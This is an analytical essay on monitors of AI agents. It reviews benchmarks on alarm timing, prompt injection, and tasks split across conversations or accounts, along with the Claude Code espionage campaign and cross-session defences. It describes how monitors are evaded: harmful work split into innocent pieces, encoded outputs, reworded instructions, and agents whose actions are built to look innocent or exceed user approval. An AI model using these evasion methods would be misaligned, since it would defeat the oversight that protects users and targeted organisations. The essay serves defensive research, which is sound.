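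The recall and timing columns in this table use different thresholds, so a developer couldn't get both results from one monitor at the same time. Suppose a monitor scores message 14 of the running example at 6 and message 25 at 9. A threshold of 5 triggers the alarm at message 14, the draft, which is early. Raising the threshold to 8 delays the alarm until message 25 and earns the point, but the monitor would then miss another attack that never scores above 7. Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold for each column separately, using the same conversations they report results on.

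They also ran a fairer test, in which they set one threshold per monitor on 58 separate harmless conversations.

| What the monitor judges | In the window | Early | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message | 33.4% | 43.5% | 1.4% | 21.6% |
| Purpose of all the tasks | 3.8% | 88.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| Latest action | 21.4% | 74.0% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Suspicious quotations | 37.8% | 52.0% | 1.9% | 8.3% |

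Late alarms are rare for every monitor, so nearly all timing errors are early alarms. The monitor without memory now beats the one that judges the latest action with the full history, though it misses a fifth of the attacks altogether. Choosing thresholds on the test data raised Gemma's window scores by about 12 percentage points on average over 500 random choices of the separate conversations.

### What sets off the early alarms

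Some of these alarms are early by a single message. The monitor that judges the purpose of the tasks also scores the user's messages, but the window can open only at a message from the agent. In the running example, the user asks for the email to go out at message 24 and the agent agrees at message 25. An alarm at message 24 gets no credit, though its timing seems close to ideal because the user has made the request and the agent hasn't yet acted on it. When the researchers ignored all scores on messages that didn't come from the agent, this monitor's window score rose from 16.6% to 41.0%, almost as high as the score of the monitor that judges the agent's action. Its timing is therefore much better than the original score indicates.

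Other alarms came well before the window. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 of them, from three monitors. Two flagged steps that were already harmful, so the label was late. Eighteen flagged preparation, such as drafting a forged document or profiling a private person from public pages. Only one, raised when an agent read its own user's mailbox, involved no harmful content.

In the fairer test, the monitor that judges the purpose of the tasks gave an early alarm in 88.8% of harmful conversations and flagged only 8.0% of harmless ones at any point. An early alarm is therefore good evidence of an attack, at least when the harmless tasks are like these, which don't always involve the same sensitive steps as the attacks.

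But an alarm can correctly predict the outcome and still sound before the agent has attempted a harmful action that a reviewer could block. At message 14, the reviewer would find a deceptive email that nobody has sent. An attacker could have asked for it, but so could a security team that trains staff to recognise such emails, and the forecast alone doesn't establish which of them did.

Developers disagree about whether to reward this kind of early warning. *SafetyDrift* (2026) presents a monitor that warned of 94.7% of violations by agents, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and treats the lead time as an advantage. If the window opened only at the violation, most of those warnings would score nothing on the Oxford benchmark. Warnings from RECAST, the forecaster that warned more than two turns ahead, would have the same problem.

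There is good reason to distrust early alarms, though. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor with 847 hand-written patterns on coding agents that depart from their assigned task. The monitor flagged 86% of these agents, but only 23% of those alarms came within three steps after the departure, compared with 24% expected from random timing. More than three quarters came before the departure, on harmless steps. Monitors that judged the meaning of an action scored about four times as high on timing. If every run in a comparison later goes wrong, a monitor that reacts to harmless code can appear to predict the failures.

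Models still stop runs too early when the window for stopping opens sooner. In *PASTABench*, the window opens at the first visible sign of risk, such as a label marking a file as restricted, and closes just before the agent does irreversible damage. The 16 language models that Sun and colleagues tested stopped 46.6% of runs too early on average and 0.4% too late. The best model both stopped inside the window and named the right type of risk in 40.7% of runs.

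Sun and colleagues blame keywords for many of the early alarms. They replaced words such as "transfer" and "knife" with neutral ones and ran some of the models again. In 115 runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's alarm moved from too early into the window. The openly available QwQ-32B had fired early about as often, but only 27 of its alarms moved into the window. They conclude that QwQ depends more on keywords. I find this hard to follow, because a keyword can't have caused an early alarm that stays early without it. Their reading would make sense if most of QwQ's early alarms had disappeared, but the count of alarms that moved doesn't show whether they did.

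### When harm cannot be undone

A defender of early alarms could reply that the Oxford score counts a stop one message too early the same as a complete miss. If an agent is about to leak data or wipe a database, stopping it at the draft is far better than not stopping it at all.

This depends on how likely the monitor is to miss a later chance. Let $p$ be the probability that the conversation ends in harm and $m$ the probability that a monitor that waits will fail to stop it in time. If $H$ is the cost of the harm and $c$ the cost of interrupting a harmless task, stopping now is better when

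$$p\,m\,H > (1-p)\,c.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $m = 0.05$, the harm has to be at least 180 times as costly as the interruption. Leaking a customer database probably is, while an embarrassing email may not be. If the monitor were certain to catch the harmful action later, $m$ would be zero and there would be no reason to stop early, however terrible the harm. (The calculation ignores false alarms by the monitor that waits.)

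*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor with this trade-off in mind. It labels the first visible sign of risk, the step that breaks the rules, and the last step at which someone could still prevent the harm. Before the first sign, the training rewards the monitor for letting the agent continue. Between the sign and the violation, asking the user a question earns the highest reward, and stopping earns half as much. At the last step where the harm can be prevented, only stopping earns a reward.

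The comparison also shows how many safe runs a monitor can interrupt if it flags too readily. ShieldAgent, an earlier monitor, failed to intervene in time in only 4.7% of unsafe runs, but it flagged 65.3% of safe ones. The larger version of StepSafe failed in 21.7% of unsafe runs and flagged 25.2% of safe ones. If one run in 1,000 were unsafe, ShieldAgent would interrupt about 2,400 more safe runs than StepSafe for each additional harm it prevented. That might be acceptable for an agent that controls a power station, but few people would accept it in an office assistant.

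A milder response to an alarm makes $c$ smaller. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that checks the company's coding agent's risky actions before they run. If the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands the decision to a person. A false alarm therefore usually causes one retry.

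### Judging the action instead of the text

On injections, the monitor that judged the purpose of the tasks had an AUC of 0.521, barely better than chance. A monitor given the same history that judged the agent's latest action had an AUC of 0.985, and its first alarm fell in the window in 94.9% of cases.

Every injection transcript contains the planted instruction, including the harmless ones. Suppose an agent is summarising reviews of the detective novel, and one review contains an order to reveal the murderer. In one run the agent obeys, and in another it ignores the order and describes the setting. The malicious text is the same in both, so a monitor that judges the text will rate both as suspicious. With Gemma, the monitor that judges the purpose of the tasks gave 63% of the harmless transcripts the highest possible score, so no usable threshold could bring its false-alarm rate under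 the 10% limit.

A more controlled comparison supports this explanation. Pramod and colleagues started with a monitor prompt that asks whether the tasks are malicious. They then showed the monitor the agent's messages as well and asked whether the agent's latest action is malicious. AUC on injections rose from 0.511 to 0.852 with Gemma and from 0.617 to 0.987 with Qwen3.6. The guard models did worse than the best action-based monitors, with AUCs of 0.80 for Llama Guard 4 and 0.63 for Qwen3Guard. Their categories describe harmful content, and none covers an agent that follows a politely worded instruction from a third party.

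The gain came with only a slight drop in AUC on divided tasks, from 0.960 to 0.952. For all ten language models the team tested as monitors, judging the action with the full history also gave better timing on these tasks than judging their purpose. The action-based monitor was much weaker on injections when it used the smallest model, which has 2 billion parameters. Its AUC was 0.81, and its first alarm fell in the window in only 26% of cases.

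Two features of the test help the action-based monitors. First, it counts a transcript as harmless if the agent ignores the planted instruction. This makes sense if the goal is to stop harmful actions, but a company looking for poisoned web pages would still want the alarm. Second, each harmful transcript had to include a first response in which the agent named the injected target or said it was following the instruction. A real agent may act harmfully without announcing it so clearly.

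Anthropic's coding monitor takes the same idea further. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. The agent therefore can't persuade the monitor to approve an action, and text planted in a web page never reaches it. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and tool results made the monitor worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had approved. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

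The deployed version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real actions that overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. The main alternative, having people approve each action themselves, works less well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands slipped into their sessions, while the monitor caught 89%.

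Anthropic also commissioned an outside test in which no injection succeeded against three of its models with the monitor on. This is limited evidence that the monitor works, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it.

### Alarms before a refusal

A monitor may also interrupt an agent that was about to refuse. To measure this, Pramod and colleagues copied 548 harmful conversations up to the message where the agent first commits to something harmful, and replaced that message with a refusal. They kept the thresholds that flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless conversations.

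With most models, the monitors that judge actions flagged between 28% and 48% of the copies. Those that judge the purpose of the tasks flagged between 82% and 99%, excluding one model that couldn't use a comparable threshold. The purpose monitors typically scored the refusal itself between 8 and 9.3 out of 10. They apparently treat a refusal that mentions fraud as confirmation that the tasks are fraudulent, which is in a sense correct.

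The paper's conclusion that monitors don't understand refusals is fair only for the monitors that judge the tasks. With nearly every model, the action-based monitors flagged at most 1% of the refusals. Their alarms came earlier, in text that each copy shares with its harmful original, where no monitor can tell the two apart. The 28% to 48% is another measure of early alarms, in conversations that end safely.

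If the agent would refuse nine times in ten, a monitor that stops the conversation before it answers usually prevents nothing. The company may still want to know what the user was attempting, but it could find that out without interrupting.

### One author, and an attacker who cannot change the plot

A single Gemma model completed all the transcripts and simulated all the agent's tool results for divided tasks. It was also given the attacker's goal to help it interpret ambiguous requests, and it sometimes acted on that goal too soon. In a check on 50 harmful conversations, hiding the goal from the model barely changed how well a monitor detected the attacks, but other patterns in the model's output could still reveal them. Results from other monitor models can't rule this out, because they all read the same transcripts.

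The onset labels for divided tasks also come from a language model, Claude Opus 5. When a model from another company labelled 40 of the conversations, it chose the same message in 27. Most of the disagreements were about whether an action was harmful at all. In 105 of the 1,164 harmful conversations, Claude found no action that was harmful in itself, and the researchers left these out of the timing results. A score that depends on the exact message is therefore uncertain too, especially when the window is short. With four extra messages before the window, the score of the monitor that reads quotations rose from 49.5% to 63.3%.

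The benchmark has no adaptive adversary either. In a small additional experiment, Gemma reworded the agent's explanations or the planted instructions to get past a monitor, with up to five attempts per transcript. It succeeded in at most 5 of 40 cases, and in at most 1 of 40 against the action-based monitor at its normal thresholds. But Gemma could change only the wording, while a real attacker could choose different actions.

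Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's coding monitor under more realistic conditions by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the monitor in response, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, measured partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Agents that plan their own evasion are harder to catch. Pramod and colleagues cite SLEIGHT-Bench, a test in which the agent is the adversary and its actions are designed to look innocent. At a 1% false positive rate, a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of the test's 40 attacks in all ten attempts at each.

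## Harm spread over separate conversations

Every attack in the Oxford benchmark takes place within one conversation, so a monitor that reads the whole transcript has all the evidence. A user can instead start a new conversation for each step of an attack. A monitor that reads one conversation at a time may then never have enough evidence to justify an alarm.

If a reader asks all three questions about the detective novel in one conversation, a monitor that uses them together can put the chance of an attack at about 50%. If the reader asks each question in a new conversation, a monitor that reads only that conversation can't put the chance above about 1%.

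A better classifier can't close this gap, because 1% is the correct estimate from one conversation. Forecasting doesn't help either, since each conversation will end harmlessly.

### An espionage campaign in harmless-looking pieces

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the Chinese state sponsored the group, which targeted roughly 30 organisations. The group's software divided the work into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms testing defences.

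Anthropic says it detected the activity because it was sustained, so a pattern of use rather than a single request seems to have prompted the detection. At the campaign's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. Anthropic spent the ten days after detection mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. It doesn't say when the campaign began, so the delay before detection is unknown, but the response came too late to prevent a handful of intrusions.

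The incident is good evidence that real attackers divide their work and that this can get past a company's safeguards for a while. It is weaker evidence that no single conversation contained enough to raise an alarm. Claude kept track of the operation across several days of sessions, and some of those sessions may have revealed a lot. The conversations may often have lacked evidence about permission, since a request to test an organisation's defences looks much the same whether or not the organisation agreed to it. A group that sent a few requests a day would also have been harder to notice.

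This way of working has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes similar operations by actors ranging from state services to lone individuals, some of whom can now rely on publicly available software. Anthropic found no hacking with its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against it. That is encouraging, but the report covers only the misuse that Anthropic detected.

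### Permitted parts and a forbidden whole

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that this weakness is built into any filter that judges one text at a time. They write a forbidden result $w$ as

$$w = S(e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n),$$

where the $e_i$ are permitted pieces and $S$ is the structure that joins them. If the user requests each piece in a separate conversation, the filter correctly passes all of them. It has no access to the other pieces or to $S$. Forbidding the pieces as well doesn't solve the problem, because every text can be broken down further, in the end to single letters, and a model that may not write letters is useless.

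The argument assumes that the user knows the structure, knows which pieces to ask for and can put them together. Glukhov and colleagues admit that this can be a strong assumption. Someone who can request a forbidden text letter by letter must already know the text, so they learn nothing from the model. How much an attacker gains from larger pieces depends on the task.

Their formal impossibility theorem concerns encoded harm instead. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, that a forbidden text remains forbidden when encoded if the user can decode it, and that the filter has no access to the user's choice of code. For any permitted answer $a$ and forbidden answer $b$, some code turns $b$ into $a$. Since the filter can't distinguish $a$ from an encoded $b$, it has to forbid $a$ too. By this reasoning, a consistent filter must permit either everything or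 nothing.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but not a low error rate. "The garden is lovely in June" could be code for the murderer's name, but it almost never is, so a filter that treated the sentence as harmless would rarely be wrong in ordinary use. The theorem also doesn't cover filters that read the request together with the answer, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, or monitors that use the model's hidden states. These may be able to detect the code, but they are still vulnerable to an attack split into permitted pieces, because each request is as harmless as its answer.

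None of this rules out keeping records across conversations. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with user monitoring and access controls. A follow-up by Glukhov and others, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), proposes judging answers by what they would help a user infer, and concludes that any proper defence of this kind will make the model less useful to harmless users.

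### Combining a guarded model with an unguarded one

An attacker may not need to know a task's structure if another model can supply it. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weak one that doesn't. The strong model does the difficult but harmless parts of a task, and the weak model does the easy but harmful parts. In some of their experiments, the weak model also worked out which harmless questions to ask.

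One test called for 300 programs that each contained a deliberate security flaw. Alone, the strong model, Claude 3 Opus, never produced one, and the weak model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, succeeded in at most 3.3% of cases. Together they succeeded in 42.7%. The gain varied widely between weak models, and combining Mixtral 8x7B with Opus raised its rate only from 25.3% to 31.3%. Another language model judged whether the programs worked, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the jump from 3.3% to 42.7% is too large to dismiss.

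In this attack, the strong model writes only ordinary programs. Even a perfect monitor of its answers would have nothing to flag, because the harm first appears in the output of the other model, which may run on the attacker's own computer.

### Keeping a record of each user

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested monitors that keep track of a user's earlier conversations. They needed questions that models with safeguards refuse, strong models can answer and weak models get wrong, because otherwise an attacker would have no reason to split them up. Only 50 biology questions out of 4,800 machine-written candidates met these criteria, along with some on cybersecurity.

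A weak model then split each biology question into innocent-looking ones and combined the replies. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly, while the split attack got 50.6% right. Refusals count as wrong answers, so a fairer baseline is the weak model's own score, which was close to random guessing on these multiple-choice questions.

To test detection, Brown and colleagues also split questions on similar subjects that models readily answer, and treated the resulting prompts as harmless. Judging one prompt at a time, Llama Guard 3 could barely distinguish these from the attack prompts, with an AUC of 0.60. Training it on examples of this exact attack raised the AUC to 0.76.

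Their user-level monitor keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts and has a language model judge them together. AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the specially trained Llama Guard. Keeping the most suspicious prompts works better against padding than keeping the latest ones, but adding enough harmless questions still caused many more false positives.

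A monitor with an AUC of 0.86 could also miss most harmful users if it had to keep false positives low, as a monitor of millions of people would. If the scores of harmful and harmless users followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch only about 21% of harmful users at a 1% false positive rate.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, record what users have obtained instead of how suspicious their prompts look. Experts list the components of known attacks. After each session $j$, a language model reads the answers and produces a list $v_j$, with a 1 for every component that the session supplied and a 0 for the others. The user's record is

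$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_k,$$

which has a 1 for every component that any of the $k$ sessions supplied. Magnet flags the user when the record covers a set share of the components of any listed attack.

| What the monitor judges | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
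| Components obtained in all sessions (Magnet) | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from looking across sessions at all. Magnet's lead over the simpler cross-session monitor is small for a test with 336 cases, though it was larger when an attacker flooded the history with copies of one session. The test covered only two kinds of attack. Magnet can't detect an attack that nobody has listed.

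Magnet also never deletes entries from its record, which could be a problem for people who use a model every day. Suppose an attack has five components, and each session of a harmless programmer has a 1% chance of supplying each component. The chance that the programmer has supplied all five is about 1% after 50 sessions and 97% after 500. Deleting old entries would fix this, but a patient attacker could then wait for the deletion.

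### Evidence from many accounts

Keeping a record of each user helps little if the attacker opens a new account for every conversation. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed for this case. An ordinary monitor scores each conversation, and the system then groups similar conversations from different accounts. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together. This happens rarely, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

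Brown and colleagues hid hacking campaigns among harmless conversations. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. At the same false positive rate, the ordinary monitor caught 55%. The advantage is modest, and they found that it shrinks as the harmless traffic grows. They count a campaign as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, but an attacker with other accounts could then continue.

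Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its workings. They found that changes in vocabulary could scatter related requests among different groups, and the team revised the design in response. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse variants of the same attack from several accounts. It may be more dependable at catching jailbreaks than divided tasks, since near-copies are easier to group than the dissimilar parts of a divided task.

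Similar requests can come from people who aren't working together. Suppose three accounts each ask one of the questions about the novel. The accounts may belong to one person or to three strangers, and the company receives the same text in both cases. Sun and colleagues, who studied attacks from accounts that a company can't link, prove that no monitor can distinguish such cases using only the requests. Forecasts, hidden states and anything else the company computes from those requests can't distinguish them either.

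To separate this problem from poor classification, they told a monitor exactly which component each request would supply. The harmless requests in the table asked for the same components as the attacks.

| How the monitor keeps its record | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests denied |
|---|---|---|
| Separately for each account | 100% | 0% |
| For all accounts together | 0% | 22.3% |
| By who actually shares the answers | 0% | 0% |

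Only the last monitor is both safe and usable, and it relies on information that no company has. A company could instead distrust new accounts. In a simulation with perfect information about the requests, this stopped every attack and blocked about 0.8% of the matched harmless requests, provided that harmless users had stable accounts and attackers got one attempt. If harmless users also came through new accounts, it blocked 17.5% of their requests. Even when harmless users had stable accounts, 37% of attacks succeeded if attackers got two attempts.

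### Privacy, false accusations and new accounts

A monitor that works across conversations has to keep information about everyone, because nobody knows in advance which harmless question will matter later. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes searching past conversations for requests that might serve the same hidden goal as the current one. This requires storing old requests, which may include medical questions, legal problems and confidential work. Magnet's list of components is less intrusive than the full text, but someone contesting an accusation would probably need the original conversations.

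Monitoring across accounts adds the risk of guilt by association. If a newspaper reports a software flaw, thousands of strangers may ask about it on the same day, and one person's suspicious conversation could count against the others. In the test by Brown and colleagues, a false positive rate of 1.47% meant wrongly flagging about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations. That rate is about 30 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's production classifiers refuse. Wrongly banning an account is also a more serious mistake than wrongly refusing an answer, so such evidence seems better suited to starting an investigation than to punishing anyone automatically.

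Stricter identity checks would make accounts harder to replace. Sun and colleagues mention reliable links between accounts, payment, reputation and privacy-protecting credentials, but all make access harder for some legitimate users. These measures can also identify the wrong person. In one of the 2026 cases Anthropic describes, criminals spent about three weeks using a stolen API key, a code that gives software access to a model through a customer's account. A monitor that kept a record for that account would have mixed the criminals' requests with the customer's, and banning the account would have cut off the customer too.

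An attacker can also divide a task among several providers. Each, including Anthropic, can monitor only the use of its own models, so each has only part of the evidence. The providers could share their records, but that would spread sensitive conversations more widely and still miss any work the attacker does with a model on a private computer.
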